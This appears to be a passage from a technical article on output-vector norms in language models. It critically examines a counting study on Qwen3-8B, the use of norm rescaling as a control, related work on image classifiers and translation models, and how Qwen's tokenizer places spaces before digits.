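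Xu changed the hidden states directly, so the experiment shows that their components along these directions affect predictions. The model might never produce the changed states itself, though, so the size of the effect is less certain. Xu's transplants from texts where the model favored the first text's second choice are a more natural test. In nine models, these transplants closed a median of 15 to 54 percent of the gap between the two texts' log-odds for the two leading tokens, beyond what random transplants did. In Qwen3-8B, the model in Garcia's counting study, the figure was 13 percent, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Xu didn't test counting questions or chat-formatted prompts, so the digits may behave differently.

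### What norms alone would have predicted

When models predict real text, the hubs are the most common tokens. If length decided which tokens a model favours, as in the random-direction estimate, the hubs would instead be the tokens with the longest output vectors. Those tokens are fairly uncommon in Lopardo and colleagues' plot of OLMo-1B, and often very rare in GPT-2 small. Ranking tokens by length would therefore pick out the wrong ones in both models, although this comparison is rough because the hub study used neither model.

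Distances between output vectors don't help explain which tokens models favour either. Nielsen and colleagues also looked for another kind of hub, tokens whose output vectors are among the nearest neighbours of many other output vectors. These hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces and fragments of code, and common tokens were no more likely than other tokens to be among the strongest hubs. These distances leave out the hidden state, which the model compares with each output vector.

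The findings also give reason to doubt that averages are a good benchmark. Garcia's figure of 11 percent comes from comparing the digits' vectors with the average vector in Qwen3-8B, which weights about 150,000 tokens equally. At the start of an answer to a counting question, a digit competes with other digits and a few likely opening words. The relevant comparison is with those tokens, in the hidden states that the question produces.

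Length still matters in all of these results. The push from GPT-2's constant vector is a dot product, so a token whose output vector already points along the constant vector would get a bigger boost if its output vector were longer. Removing the constant vector removes the whole push, so it can't separate the effect of each output vector's length from the effect of its direction. To do that, an experiment has to change the lengths of the output vectors while keeping their directions fixed.

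## Norm rescaling as a control

Norm rescaling multiplies chosen output vectors by positive numbers and changes nothing else in the model. In a model without biases, multiplying a token's output vector by $s$ multiplies its logit by $s$ in every context. If the model picks the wrong token before rescaling and the right one afterward, the new lengths corrected the error. It is harder to establish whether the old lengths caused the error, and the answer depends on how large the factors were.

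### The procedure

Take a set of counting questions with answers from 1 to 9. The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose the candidate tokens (here the nine digits) and the factors before seeing any results.
2. Run the model on the questions and record its full-vocabulary and restricted accuracy.
3. Multiply each candidate's output vector by its factor. If the model uses the same matrix for its input, first make a separate copy for the output.
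4. Measure both accuracies again on the same questions.
5. Run the edited model on unrelated text, and measure how much worse it predicts that text and how often it outputs a candidate where none belongs.

The fourth step needs no new run of the model. The model computes the hidden state before it uses the unembedding matrix, so the new logits are the old ones times the factors, and one run gives both accuracies at every factor. But greedy generation needs a new run, because a different first token changes the hidden states that follow.

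The fifth step matters because lengthening a token's vector affects its logit in every context. Suppose "7" has a logit of 10 and a probability of 0.01 percent somewhere in a news story. Lengthening its vector by 10 percent adds 1 to the logit and multiplies the token's odds by 2.7, which does little harm. Doubling the vector's length adds 10 to the logit, multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the probability to 69 percent.

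There is a theoretical limit on this harm, but it is too loose to replace the measurement. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MuonIO*, prove that editing the unembedding matrix can move at most this much probability from some tokens to others:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|h\|\,\max_i \|\Delta w_i\|$$

Here $\Delta w_i$ is the change in token $i$'s output vector. If the vector has norm 1.5 and the hidden state has norm 64, lengthening the vector by 10 percent gives a limit of 4.8. No edit can move a total probability of more than 1, so the limit is informative only when the scaling factor is within about 2 percent of 1.

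### One factor for all candidates

In the toy model, the candidates are "7" and "8", and the text contains seven cats. Doubling both digit vectors makes the model switch to the correct answer, "7", for the hidden state (1.4, 0.2) but not for (0.2, −1.4), which has the same norm.

| Hidden state | Factor | "7" | "8" | "The" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 3.20 | 1.12 | 3.60 | "The" |
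| (1.4, 0.2) | 2 | 6.40 | 2.24 | 3.60 | "7" |
| (0.2, −1.4) | 1 | −2.40 | −3.84 | 4.80 | "The" |
| (0.2, −1.4) | 2 | −4.80 | −7.68 | 4.80 | "The" |

The restricted argmax is "7" in all four rows. But with the second hidden state, the logit of "7" is negative, so lengthening the vector lowers the logit further. Shortening the vector raises the logit toward zero, which is still well below 4.8.

Multiplying both vectors by a common factor also can't help when the model ranks the digits wrongly. If the text contained eight cats and the model still produced (1.4, 0.2), doubling both vectors would only replace "The" with "7", which is also wrong.

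To see what holds in general, let $m$ be the highest logit among the candidates and $M$ the highest among all other tokens. A common factor $s > 0$ turns each candidate's logit $z_i$ into $s z_i$. If $z_i > z_j$, then $s z_i > s z_j$, so the candidates keep their order and the restricted argmax stays the same. The full-vocabulary argmax is a candidate when

$$s\,m > M$$

If $m$ is positive, the inequality holds for every $s$ above $M/m$. If $m$ is negative, the left side falls without limit as $s$ grows, so the candidate eventually loses, even if it was winning at smaller $s$.

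As $s$ grows, full-vocabulary accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions where the restricted argmax is correct and has a positive logit. That share equals restricted accuracy only if the correct token's logit is positive on every question the restricted argmax gets right. Full-vocabulary accuracy cannot exceed restricted accuracy, because a correct token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary also has the highest logit among the candidates.

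Output biases break the invariance because they don't grow with the vectors. Suppose two candidates have dot products of 2.0 and 1.8 with the hidden state and biases of 0 and 0.3. The second candidate has the higher score, 2.1 to 2.0, but doubling both vectors gives it the lower score, 3.9 to 4.0. Multiplying the biases by the same factor restores the original order. The bias that GPT-2's final LayerNorm creates preserves the invariance because it is a dot product with the output vector and so scales by the same factor.

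### Separate factors for each candidate

Giving every candidate the same norm requires scaling each vector by its own factor. The candidates then rank only by their cosine with the hidden state, which can change their order. For example, if one candidate has norm 1 and cosine 0.5 and another has norm 1.2 and cosine 0.45, the second leads by 0.54 to 0.50 per unit of hidden-state length. Rescaling both to the same norm puts the first ahead.

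Rescaling can greatly reduce accuracy even when the norms are close. In the earlier example with output vectors $(100, k, -k^2/2)$ and hidden states $(1, n, 1)$, the correct digit has the highest logit for all nine counts. The norms run from 100.0 to 108.3. If we set them all to the same value, the model still predicts counts of 1 to 4 correctly, but it predicts 4 for 5, 5 for 6, 6 for both 7 and 8, and 7 for 9. Restricted accuracy falls from nine out of nine to four out of nine. The vectors share such a long component that their cosines with the hidden state are nearly equal, so a small change in length can change which logit is highest.

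Garcia describes restricted accuracy as "invariant to norm changes". This is true when all the vectors are scaled by the same factor, as when all nine digit vectors were doubled or tripled in the counting experiment, but not when they are scaled by different factors.

### Matching competitors and boosting past them

The size of the factor determines what the experiment tests. Matching scales the candidates' vectors up to the norm of their competitors, which should fix the failure if it occurs because the candidates' vectors are too short. Boosting makes the candidates' vectors much longer than their competitors', and any token with a positive logit then wins if the factor is large enough.

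In the toy model, the vectors for "7" and "8" are equally long, but the vector for "8" has a much worse angle. Lengthening only that vector by a factor of 3.3 makes "8" win for the hidden state (1.4, 0.2), although the text has seven cats. This win is not evidence that the vector for "8" was too short. One way to check a boosting experiment is to apply the same factor to unrelated tokens with similar norms. If they start to win too, the factor is too large to show anything specific about the candidates.

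Reporting accuracy over a range of factors is more informative than reporting it at one or two, because each question that the restricted argmax gets right with a positive logit has its own threshold, $M/m$. If the candidate vectors are 11 percent shorter than their competitors, the matching factor is 1/0.89, or 1.12, and the length deficit can explain only the failures with thresholds below 1.12. If most thresholds are near 2, the deficit explains very little, even though doubling the candidate vectors would raise accuracy.

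Norm matching has been used in image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, where the most recent classes tend to get longer vectors. The usual correction multiplies all the new classes' vectors by one number, the average norm of the old vectors divided by that of the new. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) points out that this keeps the new classes in the same order relative to each other. In its experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the model learned 20 classes at a time, and the correction improved overall performance at the end by 7.5 percent.

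*Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) warns that the average is unreliable when only a few classes are new, since one unusual vector can shift it and lead to excessive rescaling. Its method therefore goes only part of the way:

$$\gamma = (1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the average norms, and $\eta$ ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full matching). Nine digits are a small group, so it makes sense to test factors above and below the matching value.

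### Length depends on the coordinates

Multiplying a vector by a positive number keeps its direction, but only when we measure direction from the same origin. Write an output vector as the average vector plus a remainder, $w = \mu + w'$. Rescaling it and then subtracting $\mu$ gives

$$s\,w - \mu = s\,w' + (s-1)\,\mu$$

Lengthening an output vector makes its centred vector longer, but it also adds a multiple of the average vector, which usually changes the centred vector's direction. In the toy model, the centred vector for "7" is (0.2, 1.4). If we double the original vector and subtract the same average as before, the centred vector becomes (2.2, 3.4), which is almost three times as long and points 25 degrees away from its old direction.

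Scaling the average vector $\mu$ by $s$ adds the same amount, $(s-1)\,\mu \cdot h$, to every candidate's logit, though this amount varies from text to text. When doubling raises the logit of "7" by 3.20, the average vector contributes 2.64 and the part specific to "7" contributes 0.56. Much of the effect is therefore a general increase in the candidates' logits that has little to do with which digit is right.

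The average vector matters in real models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, in the final versions of Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, it points almost exactly along the direction in which the uncentred unembedding matrix is strongest. Its effect on a rescaling experiment also depends on the hidden states, so the experimenter has to compute $\mu \cdot h$ on the questions being tested.

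The final normalization introduces a second ambiguity. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) writes the logits as

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the normalized vector and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the normalization's learned weights and constants ($\beta$ is zero in most RMSNorm models). We can move $\gamma$ into the matrix by multiplying each output vector by it, coordinate by coordinate, without changing any logit. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have equal norms. With $\gamma = (1, 0.5)$ they become (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), with norms of 2.06 and 1.41. A chosen factor has the same effect whether we apply it before or after this step. But a target norm translates into different factors, so "matching the competitors" can mean two different edits to the same model.

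### Other controls

The restricted argmax is the simplest alternative because it leaves the model unedited, but it doesn't measure how far the candidates were behind the other tokens.

Adding a constant $c$ to every candidate's logit does measure that gap. The best candidate wins when $c$ exceeds $M - m$, whatever the sign of its logit. For the hidden state (0.2, −1.4), where no rescaling works, adding anything above 7.2 makes "7" win. A large enough $c$ always makes full-vocabulary accuracy equal to restricted accuracy. Centring doesn't affect the gap, because the gap is a difference between logits.

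In a model without biases, scoring tokens by cosine picks the same token as setting every output vector to norm 1, because the two scores differ only by a factor of the hidden state's norm, which is the same for every token. Both methods change the relative scores of every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, including pairs unrelated to the question. Both also depend on the origin. In the toy model, "7" has a higher cosine than "The" at first, but a lower one after we subtract (2, −2) from every output vector.

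| Control | Can it reorder the candidates? | Does the result depend on the origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted argmax | No | No |
| One constant added to all candidates' logits | No | No |
| One factor for all candidates | Only if there are biases | Yes |
| Separate factors that give candidates a target norm | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine scores, or norm 1 for every vector | Yes | Yes |

A constant is therefore the better tool for measuring how far behind the candidates are, and rescaling is the right one for testing hypotheses about length itself.

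### Fixed norms in translation

Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, studied length as a cause of wrong words in the recurrent translation models of the time. One of their models translated an Uzbek sentence that quotes the scientist Anthony Fauci, and wrote "James Chan" instead. These were the three leading candidates for the surname, with a hidden state of norm 19.5:

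| Word | Norm | Cosine | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 5.25 | 0.144 | −1.53 | 13.2 |
| Fauci | 4.69 | 0.154 | −1.35 | 12.8 |
| Jenner | 5.23 | 0.120 | −1.59 | 10.7 |

For this one hidden state, the correct token, "Fauci", has the best angle and the best bias but loses because its vector is shorter. Lengthening the vector by 12 percent to match the norm of "Chan" gives "Fauci" a logit of about 14.4 and makes it win, though about 3 percent would have been enough.

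Nguyen and Chiang trained new models instead of rescaling a finished one. In these models, every output vector and the hidden state had the same norm, usually 5. They kept the biases. Compared with otherwise similar models, BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) rose by 1.0 to 3.8 points on eight of nine test sets, and the small drop on the ninth was not statistically significant.

Most of this gain may come from fixing the norm of the hidden state rather than the norms of the output vectors. On development texts, fixing only the output vectors' norms raised BLEU from 13.8 to 14.2 for Turkish and from 26.5 to 27.1 for Hungarian. Fixing the hidden state's norm as well raised the scores to 16.1 and 28.8. Current language models already get much of the benefit of fixing the hidden state's norm from their final normalization.

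Training with equal norms also failed to fix the example. The model wrote the placeholder for unknown words twice in place of the name. It got "Anthony Fauci" right only after Nguyen and Chiang added a second component that predicts words directly from the source words. In the combined model, the main output layer still had a higher cosine for "Chan" (0.546) than for "Fauci" (0.522), but the added component made the model choose "Fauci". Rescaling one vector in a finished model can therefore give different results from training with equal norms, because training also changes the angles.

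### Rescaled classifiers for rare images

An image classifier scores classes in the same way as a language model scores tokens, with one vector per class. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained classifiers on data in which some classes had thousands of images and others only a handful. The vectors of common classes ended up longer. Their correction, $\tau$-normalization, divides each vector by a power of its own norm:

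$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|^{\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau = 0$ leaves the norms unchanged, and $\tau = 1$ makes them all equal. They chose a value in between using held-out data. A second version learned one scaling factor per class from class-balanced data and kept every direction fixed. They compared both versions with fully retraining the class vectors, which can also change their directions.

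The table shows percent accuracy on Places-LT, an image dataset with 365 scene classes. Common classes have more than 100 training images, and rare classes have fewer than 20.

| Classifier | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 |
| $\tau$-normalized | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| Learned factors | 40.6 | 39.1 | 28.6 | 37.6 |
| Retrained vectors | 42.0 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 36.7 |

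Changing only the lengths did as well overall as retraining. On ImageNet-LT, a similar set of 1,000 classes, learned scaling factors raised one network's accuracy from 44.4 to 49.9 percent, and retraining raised it to 49.5. This is about the best evidence that unequal norms can cause a classifier's errors, because the factors left the directions unchanged. However, the two rescaling methods lowered accuracy on common classes in Places-LT by 5 to 8 points. Rescaling is still used, for example for rare objects in *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025).

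*A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) sets it beside a different correction, which shifts the logits by an amount based on class frequency. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the shift from Bayes' rule. A classifier's probability for class $y$ given image $x$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P_{\text{train}}(y)$. If all classes are equally common in the test, the second factor should go, which means subtracting its logarithm:

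$$z_y \;\rightarrow\; z_y - \log P_{\text{train}}(y)$$

A class that is 100 times rarer than another thus gains 4.6 in logit relative to it. According to *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026), this shift is statistically consistent for the average error across classes, so with enough data it should lead to the best possible classifier by that measure. Dividing by the norm has no comparable justification, and it has the opposite of the intended effect on negative logits, where it helps the class with the longer vector.

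Neither correction carries over directly to language models. The image tests gave every class equal weight, but commas are more common than digits in ordinary text, and a model that didn't reflect this would predict worse. Anyone who reports an improvement on counting questions therefore also has to measure how well the corrected model predicts unrelated text.

### Training with equal norms from the start

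Rescaling the norms in a trained model can't show whether models need unequal norms, because the model's other layers were trained with the original norms. Training a model with equal norms from the start is a better test.

Several designs come close to it. In *nGPT* (2024), training resets every output vector to norm 1 after each step, but the model also learns a separate scale for each token and multiplies the logit by it. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 131,000, the most likely token could then have a probability of at most about 0.006 percent. One scale shared by all tokens would solve that problem, but a separate scale for each token brings unequal lengths back, since multiplying a token's logit has the same effect as rescaling its vector. Loshchilov and Ginsburg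 (2026), in *Training nGPT*, describe a newer training recipe for this kind of model and leave detailed tests of its individual components to future work.

In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) hold the output vectors at norm 1 throughout training. Their basic model has 181 million parameters, separate input and output matrices, and hidden states with 512 coordinates. They trained it on 25 billion tokens of educational web text. Before the learned weights are applied, the final normalization gives hidden states a norm of about 22.6, so the logits can range from −22.6 to 22.6. This range is wide enough for confident predictions without a separate scale for each token.

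Models trained with this recipe reached a lower loss than well-tuned baselines. A larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters of which 810 million are active for each token, averaged 48.7 percent on five benchmarks. The same architecture averaged 47.6 percent with the Muon optimizer and 45.2 percent with AdamW.

The recipe changes much more than the output vectors, so the improvement is weak evidence about them in particular. In the closest thing to a direct test, holding each token's input vector at norm 1 did slightly better than letting the norm vary, and Hägele and colleagues applied the same constraint to the output vectors. Their results show that a language model can predict text well when all its stored output vectors have the same length. Such a model also has no unargmaxable tokens, provided it has no output biases and no two of its output vectors are identical.

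Output vectors stored with equal norms can still have unequal lengths in other coordinates. The final normalization keeps its learned weights, and moving them into the output matrix makes the norms unequal again, just as (2, 1) and (1, 2) have different lengths once their two coordinates are scaled by different amounts. Subtracting the average vector also makes the norms unequal, because a unit vector that points along the average ends up shorter than one that points away from it. The model can also favor common tokens by turning their vectors toward the average hidden state. A short output vector in a finished model may well contribute to the model's errors, but training can also make a token easy or hard to output in other ways.

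## A counting experiment that lengthened the digit vectors

Garcia's counting study rescales output vectors in a trained model. On the study's test questions, Qwen3-8B never ranks a digit first at the start of its answer. When Garcia doubled the length of the nine digit vectors, the correct digit ranked first in about a quarter of the prompts. Garcia took this as proof that competition between norms had kept digits out. The measurement fits the algebra of rescaling well, but the conclusion is much weaker. Doubling would have worked almost regardless of why the digits were losing, and several other results in the study suggest that the cause was the format of the answer.

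### The questions and the baseline

Each prompt contains an artificial passage about cats, with similar animals such as dogs mixed in. After the passage come a question about the number of cats and the instruction "Answer with just the number." The main set has 4,320 prompts, 20 for each of the 216 combinations of six counts (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12), three levels of distraction, four passage lengths and three ways of spacing the mentions. For tests of the output layer, Garcia used only the counts 1 to 9, because Qwen3-8B writes 12 as two tokens. Most headline figures come from 600 such prompts, in three batches of 200.

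The task can involve adding as well as counting. In a summary for general readers, Garcia gives the example of a passage that mentions three cats near a pond, two dogs and another three cats, where the answer is six.

The model's restricted accuracy was 13.7 percent in the main evaluation, 11.3 percent in an early run, 16.8 percent in a run of 2,000 prompts and 26.8 percent in the rescaling experiment. With 600 prompts, chance alone changes the accuracy by only one or two percentage points, so the prompts or their formatting must have differed. Accuracies from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

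### The count is in the hidden state

To test whether the model had computed the count, Garcia first trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict the count from the model's vectors. When trained on the average vector over the positions where the passage mentions the animal, the regression explained 97.7 percent of the variance in the count at the first layer and up to 99.7 percent a few layers later. The last position matters more because the model scores tokens from the vector there, not from an average. At that position, the regression explained at least 99 percent of the variance from the third layer onward, and rounding its estimate to the nearest whole number gave the right count in 98.7 percent of prompts. A separate classifier trained on the final layer got every test count right.

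*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports much the same result for seven models. When a model's answer was wrong, a last-layer probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 percent for always guessing the most common count. The paper interprets this as a late failure to output the count, but says it does not prove that the unembedding matrix uses the probe's direction.

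Garcia then compared the probe directions with the output vectors of number tokens. The absolute cosines averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 in any layer. Random directions gave 0.013, while a probe for the token the model was about to predict reached 0.115. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues (2026) also report that digit vectors are at right angles to the count directions. They trained a small correction to the unembedding matrix, which improved single-digit counting by up to 80 percent across their six models.

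A model can pick the right digit even when the cosine between the count direction and every digit's output vector is near zero. In the earlier constructed example, digit $k$ has the output vector $(100, k, -k^2/2)$, a count of $n$ produces the hidden state $(1, n, 1)$, and the count direction is the second coordinate. If we replace 100 with 1,000, the cosine between this direction and every digit vector is below 0.01, but the right digit still scores higher than the other eight for every count. The first coordinate accounts for nearly all of each vector's length, which makes the cosines tiny, but it adds the same amount to every digit's score and so doesn't affect which digit scores highest.

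These cosines are also mainly relevant to which digit the model prefers. Rescaling addresses the separate question of whether any digit beats a space or a newline.

### How short the digit vectors are

The nine digit vectors in Qwen3-8B have an average norm of 1.455, compared with 1.638 for the whole vocabulary. Their individual norms lie between the 12th and 29th percentiles. Garcia names six main competitors: the space (norm 1.845), the newline (1.835), the period, the comma, the colon and the dash. All six have a cosine above 0.50 with the average of the nine digit vectors. Pairs of digit vectors have an average cosine of 0.735.

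With these figures, a digit can still win if its vector is not too closely aligned with the space's. Suppose the hidden state points along a digit vector of average length. Per unit of hidden-state length, that digit's logit is 1.455, and another digit's is about 1.455 × 0.735 = 1.07. By the own-direction rule, the space beats the digit only if the cosine between their vectors exceeds 1.455/1.845, or 0.79.

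Garcia's 0.50 is a cosine with the average digit vector, so we have to convert it. If nine vectors of length $L$ have an average cosine of 0.735 with each other, the length of their average is

$$L\sqrt{\frac{1 + 8 \times 0.735}{9}} = 0.874\,L$$

A space vector with a cosine of 0.50 to the average digit vector has an average cosine of 0.50 × 0.874 = 0.44 with the individual digits. This gives the space a logit of about 0.81, far below the digit's 1.455. The space would have the higher logit in a typical digit's own direction only if its cosine with the average digit vector exceeded 0.90.

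The logits are closer when the hidden state favors digits in general rather than one digit. If it points along the average digit vector, the digits have an average logit of 0.874 × 1.455 = 1.27, and the space has a higher logit if its cosine with that vector exceeds 0.69. The reported figure of "above 0.50" doesn't rule this out, so the extra length of the space could matter here. Anyone can compute the exact cosine from the published weights, and it would be more useful than the percentile of the digits' norms.

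### Ten thousand random hidden states

Garcia's other evidence about length is the simulation with 10,000 random hidden states, in which no digit won. The sample was too small to conclude much from that. A million draws would have been informative, because by the random-direction estimate, nine tokens of average length would win about 59 of them, and nine tokens 11 percent shorter would win about 5.

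The simulation also produced a less extreme result, which Garcia mentions only in passing: digits reached the top 100 in 33 of 10,000 draws (0.33 percent). The estimate predicts 59 such draws for nine tokens of average length and 13 for nine tokens that are 11 percent shorter. The observed count falls between these, so the digits seem to have some disadvantage, but a smaller one than their norms suggest.

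That comparison is rough. Digit vectors point in similar directions, so several digits tend to enter the top 100 together, which lowers the number of draws that contain at least one digit even if the vectors have normal length. The estimate also leaves out any component that all output vectors share, and real hidden states aren't random.

### Doubling and tripling the digit vectors

Garcia multiplied the nine digit vectors by 2 and by 3, without any training, and scored 600 counting prompts. Both factors raised full-vocabulary accuracy from 0 to about 26.5 percent. Restricted accuracy on the same evaluation was 26.8 percent.

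The right comparison for the 26.5 percent is 26.8 percent, a difference of about two questions. The study's summary table instead lists it beside a restricted baseline of 13.7 percent, which makes it look as though longer vectors nearly doubled the model's ability to pick the right digit. That can't happen on a single set of prompts, because multiplying all the digit vectors by the same factor doesn't change restricted accuracy, and full-vocabulary accuracy can't exceed restricted accuracy.

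The experiment doesn't establish Garcia's claim that norm competition "entirely explains" the gap between full-vocabulary and restricted accuracy. Lengthening the digit vectors would have closed the gap if their length had been the cause. But doubling them puts the right digit first whenever it already leads the other digits and its logit is more than half of the highest logit in the vocabulary, whatever the reason it was behind. For the roughly 160 questions where the model ranked the right digit above the other eight, the result shows only that the digit's logit was nearly always positive and more than half of the top token's.

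The size of the factors is the main problem.

| Vector | Norm | Relative to the average digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average digit | 1.455 | 1.00 |
| Average token | 1.638 | 1.13 |
| Newline | 1.835 | 1.26 |
| Space | 1.845 | 1.27 |
| Average digit, doubled | 2.91 | 2.00 |
| Average digit, tripled | 4.36 | 3.00 |

Multiplying the digit vectors by 1.13 would make them as long as the average token's vector, and multiplying them by 1.27 would make them as long as the space vector. The doubled digit vectors are 58 percent longer than the space vector, and the tripled ones are more than twice as long. If the digits' short vectors caused the failure, most of the gain should already appear at a factor of 1.27. Garcia describes scaling the digits to target percentiles but gives accuracies only for factors of 2 and 3. The experiment also has no control that lengthens other tokens' vectors by the same amount,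 and it doesn't measure how the longer digit vectors affect predictions on unrelated text.

Another experiment shows roughly how far the digits' logits trailed those of other tokens. At each step of greedy generation, Garcia added a bonus to the logit of the digit that a probe had predicted. The model answered 4.4 percent of the prompts correctly with a bonus of up to 10, and 72.4 percent with a bonus of up to 20. Using the probe's estimate directly as the answer gave 96.0 percent, so the probe's errors explain few of the failures. In most prompts, some other token's logit must have exceeded the correct digit's by roughly 10 or more.

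Lengthening a digit vector by 27 percent overcomes a lead of 10 only if the digit's logit is already above 37. Garcia doesn't report the logits, and these prompts may differ from those in the rescaling experiment, so this only suggests a strong preference for non-digits.

### A space comes before the digit

In all 600 baseline prompts, the token with the highest logit was a newline, a space or a punctuation mark. Garcia treats these tokens as competitors that prevent the model from picking a digit. But a space or a newline also normally separates a question from a numerical answer.

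Qwen's tokenizer treats the space before a word differently from the space before a digit. A word's leading space is part of its first token, so " tokenization" becomes " token" and "ization" in an example from Qwen's documentation. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the code that Alibaba Cloud published shows that it also separates them from the preceding space. The tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, and no token can span two pieces. A run of letters or punctuation can include one preceding space in its piece, but each digit is always a piece of its own. The string " seven" can therefore be a single token, while " 7" is always two, a space and then "7".

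This code is from the first generation of Qwen models, but Qwen2 kept its pattern. Garcia's token numbers for Qwen3-8B, 16 to 24 for the digits and 220 for the space, are consistent with that pattern.

In ordinary English text, a space token by itself is nearly always followed by a digit, because the tokens for words and punctuation include any space before them, while digit tokens do not. Double spaces and rare characters are exceptions. When Qwen3-8B ranks the space first after "Answer with just the number.", a number will most likely come next, but the prompt still counts as a failure under the full-vocabulary score. Lengthening the digit vectors until digits score higher than the space would make the model write "number.7" instead of the normal "number. 7".

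This argument covers only the prompts where the space won, and Garcia doesn't break down the 600 wins by token. A newline is also a natural way to begin an answer, but punctuation straight after a full stop is harder to explain.

Over the run of 2,000 prompts, the unedited model never began its answer with a digit, but it wrote one within eight tokens for 99.7 percent of the prompts. Decoding was greedy, so each time it wrote a digit, a digit vector of the original length had given a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary. The first digit it wrote was correct more often (25.5 percent) than its top choice among digits at the start of the answer (16.8 percent). Forcing an immediate answer therefore underestimates how well the model counts, at least on these prompts.

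In another test, which allowed 15 tokens, the unedited model answered 0.1 percent correctly, and Garcia's example of its output begins "Let's see, I need to count". Greedy decoding is deterministic, so allowing 15 tokens instead of eight can't remove a digit that would have appeared among the first eight. The two tests must therefore have used different prompts or formatting. How soon the model writes a digit evidently depends on such details, even though the digit vectors have the same lengths in both tests.

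### The same vectors in other tasks

Garcia tested three other tasks with the same nine digit vectors, and two of them make a useful comparison with counting cats. These are accuracies for the unedited model, in percent:

| Task | Text before the answer | Among digits | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "3+4=" | 93.3 | 88.7 |
| List length | "Count:" | 57.7 | 0 |
| Counting animals | "Answer with just the number." | 13.7 | 0 |

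When the model can pick any token, addition keeps about 95 percent of its restricted accuracy and list length keeps none. The format explanation predicts this pattern, because an equals sign in a compact sum is normally followed directly by a digit, while a colon is normally followed by a space. The length of the digit vectors can't explain the pattern alone, because the vectors are identical in all three rows.

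The comparison is imperfect because addition is easier for the model, and its hidden state may favor the right digit strongly enough there to overcome the digit vector's shorter length. Still, the model ranked the right digit above the other eight in more than half of the list-length prompts, but never ranked that digit first among all tokens.

The study's probabilities and ranks are less consistent. On another 400 prompts, the digits together received at most 1.5 percent of the probability in every category, including arithmetic. This is hard to reconcile with 88.7 percent accuracy on addition unless those prompts ended differently. Garcia also reports a median rank of 21,186 for the correct digit in addition, measured with the logit lens at the last layer. But if the correct digit ranks first in 88.7 percent of prompts, its median rank on those prompts is 1. For counting animals, the same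 method gives a median rank of 55,980, while a direct measurement puts the correct digit between 9th and 93rd on average, depending on the count. The direct figures are more credible, and they place the correct digit already among the model's leading candidates.

Garcia also tested the model on natural-language questions and wrote 540 prompts about eight kinds of things, such as birds, tools and books, in eight styles, including recipes and news reports. With Qwen's chat formatting, the first whole number in the model's output was correct 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 24 percent on the artificial passages. Garcia suggests that natural questions are closer to the training data. That may well explain part of the gap, but the scoring also differed. The model could write up to 15 tokens on the natural-language questions, while the lower figures required a digit immediately.

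In chat format, the model's final answers were 91 percent accurate, compared with 22 percent for the digit at the first position. Its first token was a marker that opens its reasoning. Garcia argues that the reasoning gets around the misaligned count direction without correcting it. This plausibly explains how the model finds the right digit, since written reasoning gives it more steps to work out the count. But it doesn't resolve the problem with the explanation based on vector length, because the model still outputs its final answer using digit vectors of the original length.

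Garcia checks whether the prompts are to blame by comparing four formats, from raw text to full chat formatting. Accuracy stayed between 9 and 21 percent across them. However, this was accuracy among digits only, which leaves out spaces, newlines and reasoning markers, so it can't show how the format affects the gap between restricted and full-vocabulary accuracy.

### A test that could separate the explanations

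Both explanations predict the published result for factors of 2 and 3, but their predictions differ when the prompt already contains the text that comes before the answer.

An experimenter could take the same 600 prompts, append the space or newline that the unedited model ranks first, and score the next token over the full vocabulary. If that token is another newline or the start of a phrase such as "The answer is", the experimenter would keep adding tokens until the next one should be a number. They would also need to measure restricted accuracy again at the new position, because the added text changes the hidden state.

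If the format explains the gap, full-vocabulary accuracy should come close to restricted accuracy without any change to the vectors. If the model still picks other tokens over digits from the full vocabulary, especially tokens that make no sense in that position, the length of the digit vectors becomes a plausible explanation. Multiplying the digit vectors by 1.13 would then test whether matching the average token's length is enough, and multiplying them by 1.27 would test whether matching the space token's length is.

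The order of these two steps matters because even a modest factor can override a correct prediction. If a space should come next, and the model gives it a probability of 95 percent and the right digit 1 percent, their logits differ by the logarithm of 95, or about 4.6. If the digit's logit is 20, lengthening its vector by 23 percent gives it a higher logit than the space. So when the model picks the digit at the matching factor, this is evidence about length only at a position where a digit should come next.

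The test needs no training, and Garcia says the study's experiments can be reproduced on an ordinary processor. The run of 2,000 prompts already suggests an answer, since the model picked a digit within eight tokens almost every time. Recording which tokens came before the digit, and how often the model picked a digit as soon as a number was due, would measure this directly.

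## Why accuracy stopped near 60 percent

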